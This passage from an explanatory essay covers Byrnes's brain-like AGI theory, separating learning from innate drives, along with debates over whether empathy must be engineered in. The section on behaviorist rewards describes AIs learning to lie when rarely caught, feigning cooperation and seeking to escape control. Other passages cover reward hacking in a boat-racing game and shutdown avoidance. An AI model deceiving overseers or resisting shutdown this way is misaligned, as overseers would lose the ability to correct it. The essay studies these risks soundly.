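# Brain-like AGI with human learning algorithms but different innate drives: what people could and could not predict about it

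## What brain-like AGI is, and how a learning system differs from its drives

Brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a hypothetical machine that would have something like the full range of human intellectual abilities, and would have them for the same algorithmic reasons as people. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, first published a fifteen-part series on the safety of such machines in 2022 and was still revising it in June 2026. He argues that the human brain combines powerful learning algorithms with a set of inherited drives, and that programmers could reproduce the learning algorithms while leaving out most of the drives. The resulting machine would learn and plan much as people do, but might have no compassion, guilt or pride. People usually predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place. How well this would work on such a machine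 depends on which parts of the human mind it shares.

### The definition

Byrnes uses "AGI" for any algorithm that can figure out an unfamiliar situation and get things done in it, using language, science and technology, roughly as adult humans and their societies can. "General" does not mean able to solve every problem, since no algorithm could do that. People reached the moon by inventing the science and machinery the trip required, although they had not evolved a capacity for it as birds evolved one for building nests. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, his summary of the January 2026 revision, Byrnes gives a more commercial test, which is whether the algorithm could write a business plan, found a company and grow it over some years to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human intervention.

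A brain-like AGI would get this ability from the same algorithmic ingredients that give it to people. Under the definition, researchers might find those ingredients by studying the brain or reinvent them without looking at it. Byrnes compares this work to that of the Wright brothers, who borrowed a good deal from soaring birds but left out the flapping and took propellers from airships. He does not recommend building brain-like AGI, which he expects would probably kill everyone. He regards it as a threat to prepare for, as an earthquake engineer prepares for earthquakes.

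Brain-like AGI is different from whole-brain emulation, which would copy one particular brain in fine detail and run the copy on a computer. A successful emulation would have that person's memories, habits and instincts, whereas a brain-like AGI would start with the brain's learning rules and acquire its own knowledge. Byrnes thinks this requires understanding far less of the brain, because a learning rule is much simpler than what it produces. Many programmers can write an image classifier, for example, but nobody can fully explain what its hundred million trained parameters do. Developers could also leave out parts of the brain that intelligence does not need. Some people live independently and make plans without a cerebellum or one hemisphere of the cortex, and developers will not need to work out how the brainstem coordinates vomiting. They might also leave out the circuits behind kindness,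 which would create a safety problem.

Brain-like AGI also differs from a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing, and this training directly pushes it to produce similar text. By contrast, a person who watches a neighbour shout at a dog learns that the neighbour shouts at dogs, but will start doing the same only if it seems worth doing. Byrnes calls the language model's direct step from prediction to behaviour "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and says that nothing in biology resembles it. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, adds in an essay for Asterisk that a language model stops gaining knowledge when its training ends, whereas a brain keeps learning for as long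 as it runs.

### Two subsystems

Byrnes sorts the parts of the brain by whether they "learn from scratch". A part that learns from scratch produces useless output until it has learned from experience, like a randomly initialised neural network or a blank memory stick. In *Two subsystems*, the third post of his series, he puts more than 90 per cent of human brain volume in this class, including the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, striatum and cerebellum. Together these parts make up the learning subsystem, which has an innate layout and innate learning rules, as any machine-learning program does, but no innate knowledge of the world.

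The steering subsystem is the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains reactions that the genome specifies, such as getting goosebumps when cold, treating the edge of a cliff as bad, and starting to reward the search for food when undernourished. Byrnes compares these to the lines of code in tax software that attach a particular form for California residents.

The steering subsystem needs its own senses. A mouse's brainstem contains a detector for dark shapes that expand overhead, which are often diving birds, and the detector connects directly to a circuit for running away. Evolution could not have put that detector in the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its categories during life and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent birds. Concepts such as debt, popularity and soy sauce are also learned, so no inherited circuit can refer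 to them directly.

The steering subsystem is so named because it sends signals that guide the learner. According to Byrnes, a squirrel's cortex and a human cortex run broadly similar algorithms, and the squirrel learns to bury nuts because its brainstem and hypothalamus reward different things than a human's do. Similarly, a single learning program can become strong at chess or at Go depending on what it is rewarded for.

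Researchers disagree about the division. According to Byrnes, the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and the brain theorist Jeff Hawkins would accept most of it. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would reject it because they hold that evolution equipped the cortex with specialised modules. Marblestone is sympathetic but says the theory's details are far from validated. He cites a 2023 *Nature* paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This is what one would expect if evolution stored its species-specific rules there, but it does not show that the cortex starts out empty.

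A machine could have this division between a learning system and its drives whether or not the brain does. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, has a simple version of it. Its network starts with random weights and learns to play, while a few fixed lines of code check for checkmate.

### How reward joins the two

Byrnes thinks the brain runs a form of *actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning* that engineers have not yet invented. Reinforcement learning is learning from reward and punishment, as when a child touches a hot stove and does not do it again. The *reward function* is the rule that sets how good or bad each moment is for the learner, and an *innate drive* is one component of that rule, such as pain being bad. The actor, critic and model are parts of the learner.

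The "model" is a *world model*, a body of learned predictions about what leads to what (for example, that someone who jumps in a lake will get wet). It improves whenever a prediction fails, even without a reward. If a ball bounces unexpectedly, that kind of bounce will be less surprising next time.

The "critic" is a *learned reward model*, which estimates how rewarding a situation or thought will be. Byrnes calls its output the *valence guess*. A learner needs these guesses because real rewards often come late and because it needs to evaluate plans before carrying them out.

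The "actor" proposes what to do or think next. Planning means proposing several things in turn and keeping the one that scores best. A person thinks of going to the gym, then of going to the café instead, and the second thought either replaces the first or fades. Rats seem to do something similar. Researchers recorded from the hippocampus of rats at a fork in a maze and found activity representing one route and then the other.

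In Byrnes's account of the brain, these parts work in a loop. When a thought comes up, such as eating a piece of candy, a large set of predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands, respond to it. Each has learned to predict one signal from the steering subsystem, such as a sweet taste, goosebumps or tears. Byrnes calls these predictors Thought Assessors, and the learned reward model is the one that predicts overall valence. The steering subsystem combines their outputs with its own information about pain, hunger and so on, and rates the thought as good or bad. If the rating is good, the thought persists and can start to move muscles. Otherwise, another thought replaces it. Afterwards the predictors shift towards what they should have predicted, and the actor becomes more likely to produce thoughts of the kind that went well.

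The verdict usually matches the valence guess, but the steering subsystem can override the guess. For example, an animal may have learned that a cue predicts an unpleasantly salty taste. If it later runs short of salt, the cue can immediately become attractive, because the inherited circuitry responds to the predicted taste and the body's need, regardless of the old guess.

The predictors are also Byrnes's answer to the soy sauce problem. Marblestone gives the example of making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. No inherited circuit represents "scientist" or "admire". A predictor that has learned which patterns of thought tended to come before shame can still respond to the new situation and send a signal that inherited circuits can use.

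Goals are therefore different from drives. Hunger is a drive. Together with experience, it produces the goal of having lunch at a particular restaurant, and planning adds steps such as walking to the bus. In a brain-like AGI, programmers would write the drives in what Byrnes calls the reward function slot, a place in the source code where they can write whatever they like. They do have to write something there. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model of the game it plays, would, for example, make random moves forever if its reward were always zero. Byrnes concludes that every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from the reward function, but other researchers dispute this.

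### Two learners with one rule

A small calculation shows how much the reward function can change while everything else stays the same. Suppose two identical learners each keep a number, V, for the act "stop work to help a stranded colleague". V is the learned reward model's estimate for that act, and it starts at 0. After each attempt the learner receives a reward r and moves V halfway towards it:

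V ← V + 0.5(r − V)

The first learner's reward function gives +5 for seeing the colleague's relief and −2 for the delay to its own work, so r = 3. The second learner's reward function has no term for relief, so it gets only the −2 for the delay.

| Attempts so far | V with rewards for relief and delay | V with a reward for delay only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 2.25 | −1.5 |
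| 3 | 2.625 | −1.75 |

After n attempts V equals r(1 − 0.5ⁿ), so the two estimates approach 3 and −2. If continuing to work is worth 0, the first learner will now stop for the colleague and the second will drive past. Both applied the same rule to the same events from the same starting point, so an engineer who examined only the learning code would find no difference between them. Their world models may also be identical, including their predictions of how relieved the colleague will look.

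The difference doesn't always show in behaviour, either. If the stranded colleague has a tool that the second learner needs, worth +4 to its work, r rises from −2 to 2, and it will learn to stop and help. It will go back to driving past once it has a tool of its own.

### Predicting a mind and caring about it

"Empathy" can mean either working out what someone else feels or being moved by it, so the two need separate names here. *Predictive empathy* is accuracy in anticipating another mind by using one's own to simulate being in its situation. Some psychologists think much everyday mind-reading works this way. *Empathic concern* is being moved by another's welfare for its own sake.

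In Byrnes's scheme, understanding a scene and reacting to it emotionally depend on different parts of the system. His example is kittens shivering in cold rain. A pattern of activity in an adult's cortex represents the scene and helps that person recognise a photograph of it or reason about what will happen to the kittens. This takes only a world model. The predictor for crying has also learned to draw on the same pattern, so just imagining the scene can bring tears. To learn this, the predictor needs an inherited reaction to learn from, but a learner without that reaction could still know how cold the kittens are.

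A hostile learner can also use accurate predictions. A third learner, with −5 for the colleague's relief instead of +5, would have r = −7 and hold V = −6.125 after three attempts. To prevent relief, it would need to recognise it as reliably as the first learner does.

Byrnes's human example is the high-functioning sociopath. He writes that he has known a couple of them very well, and that they understood the world and themselves while apparently lacking some of the usual social instincts. Two acquaintances are thin evidence, and a brain that lacks some social instincts may still have others. But the example makes it plausible that a working human brain can understand people without caring about them. It is harder to say whether understanding and caring would be as separable in a machine that understood people by simulating them.

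### Where the idea stood in late 2026

No brain-like AGI exists. The strongest AI systems in late 2026 are language models with reinforcement learning added after the first stage of training. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) describes how this is done. At first, people rated the model's answers, and developers trained it to favour the kind people liked. Developers now also give the model tasks that a program can check, such as coding problems and mathematical proofs, and reward it for passing. This accounts for much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. Most of the knowledge in these models still comes from human text, so reward adjusts a system that has already learned by imitation, whereas in Byrnes's picture of the brain, reward is present from the start.

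Several well-funded companies are trying something closer to that picture. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, left John Carmack's company Keen in July 2026 to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. His new company, Oak Lab, aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. He estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Oak Lab's agents are designed to build a world model and use it to predict the long-term consequences of their actions, as 钟 (2026) describes in *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战*. David Silver, who led DeepMind's reinforcement learning research, raised over $1 billion in April for Ineffable Intelligence,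 which aims to use no human data. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs has raised a similar sum to work on world models that predict the results of actions, and Marblestone sees a large overlap between LeCun's proposal and Byrnes's view of the brain. Flourish, a startup backed by Jeff Bezos, is looking for new algorithms by examining neurons under the microscope, according to HeadTopics' *ジェフ・ベゾスが出資、「知能のアルゴリズム」を探す大胆な挑戦*. These are early efforts. Ineffable has no product, and the head of Odyssey, another startup in the field, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are roughly where language models were in 2019, at the time of GPT-2.

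Byrnes himself predicted in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023) that language models would level off before they could transform the world. In June 2026 he withdrew the word "plateau", but he still believes that language models will always be bad at some things that matter, even if they keep improving at others. He compares them to chess engines, which get stronger with every version but no closer to taking over the world.

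Current results count against the original wording. Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling up language models will stop working soon, and described models that carry out many long and complicated tasks without human oversight. The reworded claim is much harder to test, because it allows any amount of progress as long as some essential ability is still missing. Byrnes has never published a full case for it, partly because he worries that a correct account of what language models lack would help someone build the kind of AI he fears. He estimates that superintelligent brain-like AGI is 5 to 25 years away, but says it could come sooner or later than that.

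If he is wrong and language models are enough, then his model of the brain has little bearing on AI safety, as Marblestone concedes. An outcome between these two is also possible. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that even an AGI from a new paradigm would very likely use neural networks, and probably deep learning, so it might be fairly similar to today's systems.

How a machine learns affects where its motives come from. Marblestone told Transformer that AI based more closely on neuroscience "might be pretty dangerous", and that the industry may have avoided a danger by commercialising language models first. A model trained on a vast sample of human writing picks up an approximation of ordinary human values. A system that learns only from its own experience doesn't acquire values this way, so its motives depend far more on what its designers chose to reward. In OpenAI's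 early days, researchers trained agents on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agents drove round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

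## The argument that social instincts must be engineered in

In the earlier example, the learner that drives past a stranded colleague does so because its reward function has no term for the colleague's relief. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to lack that term too, along with nearly everything else that makes people care about one another, unless its designers find out how to write it. He makes the case mainly in *Two subsystems* and has added to it in several essays since 2025. Put as strongly as possible, it has five premises:

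1. Everything a brain-like AGI wants comes, directly or through learning, from its reward function.
2. In people, caring about others and wanting to act ethically depend on particular innate drives, the social instincts.
3. General intelligence does not require those drives.
4. Nothing that intelligence does require, including the learning algorithms and contact with people, would supply the drives or a substitute for them.
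5. Developers will take the shortest route to a capable machine, and nobody yet knows how to write social instincts as code.

The conclusion is that a brain-like AGI will care about people only as a means to something else, unless someone works out how to build social instincts or an equivalent and persuades developers to include them.

The first two premises depend on the claim that reasons motivate someone only if they lead to something that person already cares about. Suppose a stranger tells you that you ought to put pebbles in your ears. You ask why, and the stranger answers that your ears have no pebbles in them and really should. Byrnes argues that intelligence won't make this persuasive, because the stranger's reasons never connect to anything that matters to you. An appeal to fairness works on most people because they have inherited reactions that make unfairness feel bad. He takes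 no position on whether moral facts exist, but on his argument a machine could know what is ethical and still have no motive to do it.

A reader of Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) objected that much of human morality comes from culture. Very few people before the eighteenth century had the wide-ranging compassion of modern utilitarians, and those who feel it now got there through reasoning and exposure to ideas. Byrnes could accept this history and still argue that people need an inherited drive to want admiration, even if culture determines which acts they admire. The objection is stronger if a conclusion reached by reasoning can keep motivating someone without any reward. In Byrnes's model, a desire that stops predicting reward normally fades, although an agent can protect one by avoiding experiences that would change it, which is why Byrnes has never tried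 a cigarette.

### Three categories of drive

Byrnes sorts everything that could go into a steering subsystem, natural or artificial, into three categories.

| Category | Examples | Do people have it? | Would an AGI have it by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: needed for general intelligence | Curiosity; attention to people, language and technology | Yes | Yes |
| B: the rest of the human set | Sympathy, guilt, loyalty and other social instincts; hunger, pain, disgust, awe | Usually, in varying strengths | No |
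| C: anything else a designer could write | Raising a bank balance; inventing a better solar cell; doing what a supervisor wants | No | Yes |

He is unsure exactly what belongs in category A, but curiosity is his best candidate. A learner that knows nothing has no reason to explore, so it needs a reward for exploring. Researchers used such rewards to get programs through the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The drive may be necessary only at the start. An experienced machine trying to invent a solar cell would have learned that information helps, so it would look for new information even without the drive.

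A machine driven only by curiosity could spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds and learn nothing useful. Newborn babies seem to have brainstem circuits that draw their attention to faces and speech, and Byrnes expects an AGI to need something similar. This would be easy to build, because software can already recognise human speech. So category A probably includes a drive to pay attention to people, but a machine could satisfy that drive by studying them without caring about them.

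Designers choose Category C drives to match what they want done. If someone asked a machine-learning researcher to use reinforcement learning to build a program that increases a bank balance, the researcher would almost certainly write a reward that rises with the balance. No animal has such a drive. The reward would work well at first, while the program could do little beyond what its designer had in mind. A more capable program would discover that it could also raise the balance by borrowing money or hacking into the bank's website.

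Byrnes expects developers to skip category B because their careers depend on building systems that do impressive things, and a system can do impressive things without feeling guilt. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he adds that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He thinks neuroscientists who work on AI also neglect the brain's reward function. He calls the proposals by Sutton and Silver, by LeCun and by Hawkins cursory and flawed, but credits these researchers for making proposals at all.

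These are one researcher's impressions of two fields, and developers could prove the forecast wrong by taking the problem seriously. They have a commercial reason to do so, since few companies want a product that commits crimes on their behalf. A stronger reason to accept the premise is that nobody currently knows how to write code that would give an AGI compassion. Byrnes thinks the relevant circuits may also be too complicated to work out in the time between the first AGI and the first one to escape control.

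### Intelligent people with unusual social instincts

Byrnes puts social instincts in category B mainly because some people seem to be intelligent without the usual ones. The high-functioning sociopaths he knew could do mathematics and science and carry out elaborate plans. He writes that if a machine could do everything they could, people would call it an AGI without hesitation. Sociopaths can also correctly answer questions about what is honourable or just without being moved by the answers. He cites Jon Ronson's book *The Psychopath Test*, in which someone who taught psychopaths an empathy class concludes that the class had been a "finishing school" for manipulators.

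He adds autistic people, people with schizophrenia, and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and has few negative social emotions. All of these people have general intelligence, but their social drives differ greatly. He suspects that they have the same inherited circuits set to different strengths, and that a circuit can be so weak that its drive is effectively absent.

One clear case of an intelligent person without social instincts would prove the point, but none of these people lacks all of them. Byrnes acknowledges that sociopaths are more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys. In a comment on his essay *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he attributes sociopathy mainly to weak drives for sympathy and approval, and says that a separate drive for dominance may be strong in some sociopaths. Even if each social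 drive were missing in some intelligent person, intelligence might still require at least one of them, just as people can live without either kidney but not without both.

It is also hard to tell from outside whether a drive is missing. A reader of *Social drives 2* (2025) described having almost no concern for other people's distress but a very strong wish to be liked. Byrnes suggested that the reader might have this concern without noticing it, or might find other people's suffering so painful that they had learned to shut it out. The reader thought suppression explained part of it. The self-report is anonymous and Byrnes called his suggestions speculation, but the case raises a problem for his own examples. Only a person who never had sympathy would show that intelligence can develop without it, and someone who has learned never to trigger their sympathy may look much the same.

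Sociopaths also learned to speak from people who took the trouble to talk to them, and they use science, law and technology that other people built together. Nobody has observed a society of sociopaths inventing these things, so their cases may show only that one person can be intelligent without the usual social instincts in a culture that other people maintain. That may be enough for an AGI that can read what other people have written. It would be less reassuring for anyone who hopes, as Silver's company does, to build a machine that uses no human data.

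Byrnes's account of human planning creates another difficulty. In *6 reasons*, he considers an 18-year-old who wants to be a doctor in 15 years and signs up for a chemistry class. The reward of being a doctor can't have trained this behaviour, because the student has never been one. Byrnes thinks the class is attractive now because taking it brings a little pride. Someone saving up for a car likewise enjoys telling friends about the plan, or imagining telling them. If people rely on a social drive to make long plans, a machine without that drive will need something else to make the early steps attractive.

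Byrnes answers that the machine would have preferences about the future and choose actions that satisfy them. He says that sociopaths and unusually "agentic" people already plan a bit more like this. Such planning can work in a small world, since chess programs give up pieces for a later win without feeling any pride. Nobody has shown that a brain-like learner could do the same over 15 years in the real world. If it needs an extra drive to do so, that drive belongs in category A but need not be social.

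Byrnes doubts that general intelligence depends on any part of the social instincts. The human cases better support a narrower claim, that an intelligent person can have very little sympathy, guilt or desire for approval. This is enough for his conclusion, because a machine without these instincts would be indifferent to people. Even if an AGI needed other social instincts to become intelligent, such as an interest in faces or a taste for dominance, they would not make it kinder.

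### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Byrnes has spent several years trying to work out what the missing code would do. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he proposes that one circuit, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, produces four streams of reward. The stream it produces depends on whether a person sees someone else as a friend or an enemy, and on whether the other person is thinking about them.

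*Sympathy Reward* makes people find a friend's pleasure rewarding and a friend's distress unpleasant. *Approval Reward* does the same when the friend is thinking about them, so being liked feels good and being blamed feels bad. Both reverse with enemies, so people enjoy an enemy's suffering and want to pick fights. Byrnes would leave the enemy versions out of an AGI.

Sympathy Reward makes people want to comfort a friend who is upset. It also makes them want to look away, because ignoring the friend can stop their own unpleasant feeling just as well. Sympathy Reward on its own could be disastrous in a powerful machine. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes an AGI that only wants people to feel good, so it straps them to tables and puts them on heroin drips.

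Approval Reward is meant to explain why most people would never do this to someone they love. It makes them care what others, including the person they are trying to help, would think of their conduct. It also works when they are alone. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans gets a small reward from wearing them in front of those friends, and a fainter one from imagining the friends' reaction. Byrnes guesses that people imagine such reactions thousands of times a day and call the result pride. He thinks this is why people follow norms even in private, and he traces many ordinary intuitions about motives to it.

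The theory has little direct support so far. Byrnes says that, as far as he knows, scientists have not yet identified the neuron groups he proposes for "friend" and "enemy". Some psychologists have reached a similar view of pride by another route. Estrada, writing for the University of California, Santa Barbara, reports that the psychologist Daniel Sznycer calls pride "an internal reward" that draws people towards acts that make others value them. Sznycer's co-author Leda Cosmides is among those Byrnes lists as opponents of his view of the cortex. Byrnes and Cosmides could agree about what pride does and still disagree about whether the same circuit also produces sympathy.

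To put these drives into an AGI, programmers would first have to find its concepts of human emotions. Its world model would contain some pattern for "this person is pleased", but the reward function could not use that pattern until someone had labelled it. Byrnes suggests letting the AGI watch a lot of video and then searching its network for the pattern. Alternatively, the AGI could have humanlike emotions itself and use them to label other people's.

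The programmers would then have to make the machine think about people's feelings when it encounters people, perhaps with detectors for faces and voices and a slight reward for paying attention to people. Finally, they would connect those thoughts to reward. Watching videos could be enough for Sympathy Reward, but Approval Reward would require live people who react to the machine itself. Byrnes says all this would be easier with a complete model of human emotions, which he doesn't have and doesn't know how to get soon. Even an accurate copy of the human drives might have different effects in a machine that had not grown up in a human body, at human speed, among people.

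### Why the reward has to depend on thoughts

In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that an AI trained simply by rewarding good behaviour and punishing bad behaviour will eventually pretend to cooperate while looking for a chance to escape control. His argument covers any reward function that depends only on outward actions and the state of the world, which he calls "behaviorist".

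The problem is that designers can only punish the lies they detect. Suppose a lie earns a machine 1 point and costs it 10 points if someone catches it, which happens with probability *p*. The average reward for lying is then:

1 − 10*p*

If people catch three lies in ten, this comes to −2, and the machine learns to be honest in that kind of situation. If they catch one in twenty, it comes to +0.5, and the machine learns to lie. Even with the penalty raised to 100, the machine would learn to lie if it was good enough at it to be caught less than once in a hundred lies. Suppose the machine also loses 2 points whenever it thinks of what it is doing as deceiving someone. The average becomes −1 − 10*p*, which is negative even if nobody could ever find out.

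Byrnes thinks human compassion works on the same principle. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he imagines an all-powerful being who offers to buy his spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a planet of happy aliens. The planet is too far away to affect him, and nobody would ever know. He would refuse because the thought of the aliens dying is itself unpleasant.

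Such a reaction has to survive much experience that seems to contradict it. Suppose a detector in the brain has learned, from faces and voices, to respond with strength 1 when a friend is in pain. Later the friend is in pain somewhere else, and the detector responds to the thought of it. If the detector kept learning as usual, no face or voice would confirm its response. Under the halfway rule from the earlier example, its strength would fall to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and people would soon stop minding any suffering they couldn't see. Byrnes suggests that the brain prevents this by setting the detector's learning rate to zero unless a person is present. The detector would then stay at 1 and keep responding to thoughts of absent people.

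Fear of spiders needs a similar arrangement. If the fear depended entirely on seeing the spider, anyone could feel better by closing their eyes.

Engineers already use one reward that depends on what is going on inside the learner. *Reward Function Design* (2025) gives the example of curiosity, which rewards a program for encountering something new to it. Byrnes claims that a system trained by reinforcement learning needs some reward that depends on its internal state in order to have good motives. He doesn't claim that such a reward guarantees them, since he thinks curiosity makes an AGI harder to align.

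The argument for that requirement is open to question. A machine punished for a few early lies might come to dislike lying in general, and keep that dislike if its desires then stopped changing. Byrnes doubts this, because people react directly to lies they notice, so "don't get caught" should be the easier lesson to learn. Rewards that depend on thoughts could also fail. People who would be upset by someone's suffering sometimes convince themselves that the person is fine or deserves it, and a machine might similarly learn to deceive people without thinking of it as deception.

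### Absent, nonhuman and dangerous

Byrnes claims in a heading of *Two subsystems* that brain-like AGI will by default have "radically nonhuman (and dangerous) motivations". This combines several claims, and the five premises establish, at most, that the AGI will lack social instincts. A machine with only category A drives would still have the human motives of curiosity and attention to people, and would resemble a person with most of the usual drives missing.

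The conclusion that its motives will be nonhuman also depends on the premise that designers will add category C drives. This is plausible, since customers will want AGI to do particular jobs, and the obvious approach is to reward it for doing them. But whether designers add these drives is a separate question from whether the machine has social instincts, because a designer who knew how to write sympathy into a reward function could include it alongside a reward based on the bank balance.

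Showing that AGI would be dangerous takes a further premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, has argued that AGI would not automatically be nice. According to a 2016 reply on Econlib, this is a flimsy reason to worry, because no creature, group or species is automatically nice, and humanity certainly isn't. Yudkowsky's conclusion, according to the reply, needs a premise such as that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being "dangerously un-nice".

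Byrnes defends a premise of this kind in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Only a tiny fraction of possible actions would found a company or create a new science, so a machine that takes such actions must have some way of finding them. It could imitate people, as he thinks language models mostly do, and pick up their restraint in the process. Or it could search for whatever actions would achieve its goals. He thinks only this kind of search can go far beyond what people have already done.

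A search like this gives no weight to anything outside its objective. If the objective is for someone to be happy, forcibly drugging that person may score very well. Most goals are also easier to reach if the machine has more money and nobody can switch it off, a problem called *instrumental convergence*. Byrnes thinks social instincts keep most people from planning this way, so their absence matters more in a capable planner than in a simple program.

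Byrnes is happy for ruthless programs to play chess and design chips. A ruthless machine is dangerous only if its goals give it reasons to interfere with people and it is capable enough that they can't stop it. Reinforcement-learning programs like the one that drove in circles in the boat-racing game are good evidence that a search for reward will exploit loopholes. But that program couldn't hurt anyone, and the step from there to a catastrophe depends on forecasts about how capable AGI will be and how well people will control it.

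Human motives can be dangerous too. A designer who copied every human drive would also copy the pleasure people take in an enemy's suffering. By contrast, Byrnes thinks that category C may contain drives that would be very good for safety, if anyone could find them.

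## The argument that shared architecture already brings empathy

Byrnes's fourth premise was that nothing a brain-like AGI needs for intelligence would also supply social instincts or a substitute for them. Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher with a background in neuroscience, argues instead that a learner built like a mammal's brain will start to care about others by mistake, because of how it generalises from its own rewards. Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, argues that a machine able to work out what people want already has most of what it needs to be kind and lacks only one component. If either is right, designers could get, with little extra effort, the social instincts or substitute that Byrnes expects them to leave out.

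### How a selfish learner might come to value others

Millidge makes his case in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023). A brain-like learner can represent a huge number of situations, but its drives give it little reward information. Its learned reward model must therefore estimate the value of most situations from their similarity to familiar ones.

The resemblance depends on how the world model stores what it learns. A good world model compresses, so it will represent "someone hugs me" and "someone hugs her" with largely overlapping patterns of activity, rather than with two unrelated concepts of hugging. Millidge reckons that keeping self and others apart throughout would take at least twice the storage and twice the data. He thinks this overlap explains mirror neurons, cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another animal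 perform it. To him, they are no stranger than cells that respond to an object wherever it appears in view.

Suppose the reward model has learned that hugs feel good and gives similar values to similar codes. It will also give some value to her hug, even though nothing in the reward function refers to her. This is a mistaken prediction of the learner's own reward, but it makes a learner with purely selfish drives care a little about someone else. Millidge calls this "proto-empathy". He applies the same reasoning to the brain's predictors of pain and flinching, which may respond to another person's injury because the code for it resembles the code for one's own. In his view, evolution only had to strengthen empathy in some situations and suppress it in others, rather than invent it.

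The theory predicts more empathy towards those who resemble oneself. Millidge says that people empathise more with their own group than with outsiders, and more with species closely related to humans. The theory also predicts some empathy in nearly all mammals. Rats that see another rat receive electric shocks become more sensitive to pain, and rats will give up food if pulling the lever for it shocks another rat.

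These findings fit Byrnes's view about equally well. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he proposes that the brainstem contains innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking. Such detectors would presumably respond more to a chimpanzee than to a fish. He suggests that rats may help one another simply because they innately like the sound of a happy rat.

Millidge also cites a brain-imaging study of Jewish Israeli and Palestinian adolescents, who showed an initial burst of empathy towards both groups before their response to the other side fell. He infers that people learn to suppress this empathy, since evolution could not have specified in advance who the other side would be. But an inherited circuit could reverse sympathy for enemies even if people learn from experience who their enemies are.

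The disagreement about psychopathy is more important, because Byrnes uses sociopaths as evidence that intelligence does not require sympathy. Millidge points out that psychopaths usually have other problems too, including blunted emotions, risky behaviour and trouble learning from punishment. He concludes that their learned reward models work badly in general and that weak empathy is one result. If so, psychopaths are poor evidence of what a healthy learner would be like. The high-functioning sociopaths Byrnes describes, who could carry out elaborate plans, are harder to explain this way.

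Millidge expects an AGI's empathy to depend on how closely its representations of people resemble its representation of itself. Training on human text could make them more similar, but running in a data centre, with no body and the ability to copy itself, could make them less so. He suggests that developers measure an AGI's empathy during training by showing it test situations, and adjust its data or edit its representations if the empathy is too weak.

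Empathy of this kind also requires a feeling that can spill over to others. As a reader of Millidge's essay observed, people can empathise with pain because they have felt it. Byrnes puts pain and hunger among the drives that an AGI would lack by default. A machine rewarded only for inventing better solar cells would have no dislike of pain to extend to anyone, and at most might be briefly pleased when a person invented one.

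### Tofu and feta

Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that competent learners stop making this kind of mistake. Liking tofu does not make an adult like feta, even though both are foods, look alike, and can be picked up with a fork. They taste different, and adults form separate opinions of them.

He then compares eating tofu himself with his friend Ahmed eating it. Both involve tofu and eating, but only the first requires Byrnes to chew and fills his stomach. No sane adult confuses the two. Byrnes concludes that, without some special mechanism, a person's feelings about eating tofu should have no direct effect on their feelings about Ahmed eating it. The same goes for being comfortable or happy.

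This answers Millidge's point about storage. A world model can use the same concept of eating in both cases and still record who is eating, which it must do to predict who will be hungry afterwards. The reward model can use that record to learn from its wrong prediction whenever Ahmed eats and Byrnes tastes nothing.

Byrnes accepts that spillover happens briefly. A child who loves tofu may like the look of feta at first, until they taste it or hear that it isn't tofu. Similarly, a baby who likes hugs may for a moment enjoy seeing someone else get one. Byrnes doubts that the effect on motivation would last five minutes.

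### The spillover in numbers

A learner with two adjustable weights is enough to show both the spillover and its correction. Let the value it gives to a hug be:

V = w₁·(hug) + w₂·(it is me)

"Hug" is 1 whenever anyone gets a hug. "It is me" is 1 if the learner gets the hug and 0 if someone else does. Both weights start at 0. The learner receives a reward of 1 when it gets a hug and 0 when someone else does. After each hug, the learner subtracts V from the reward and adds half the difference to each weight that was in use.

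The first time someone hugs the learner, V is 0 and the reward is 1, so both weights rise to 0.5. The learner now values being hugged at 1, which is correct. It also values someone else being hugged at 0.5, although it has never been rewarded for that, and this is what Millidge calls proto-empathy.

When the learner next sees someone else get a hug, it expects 0.5 and receives 0, so w₁ falls to 0.25. Its own hugs are now undervalued at 0.75, and the next one raises both weights by 0.125. If the two kinds of hug keep alternating, the values change as follows:

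| Event | w₁ (value of another's hug) | w₂ | Value of own hug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own hug | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Another's hug | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Own hug | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 |
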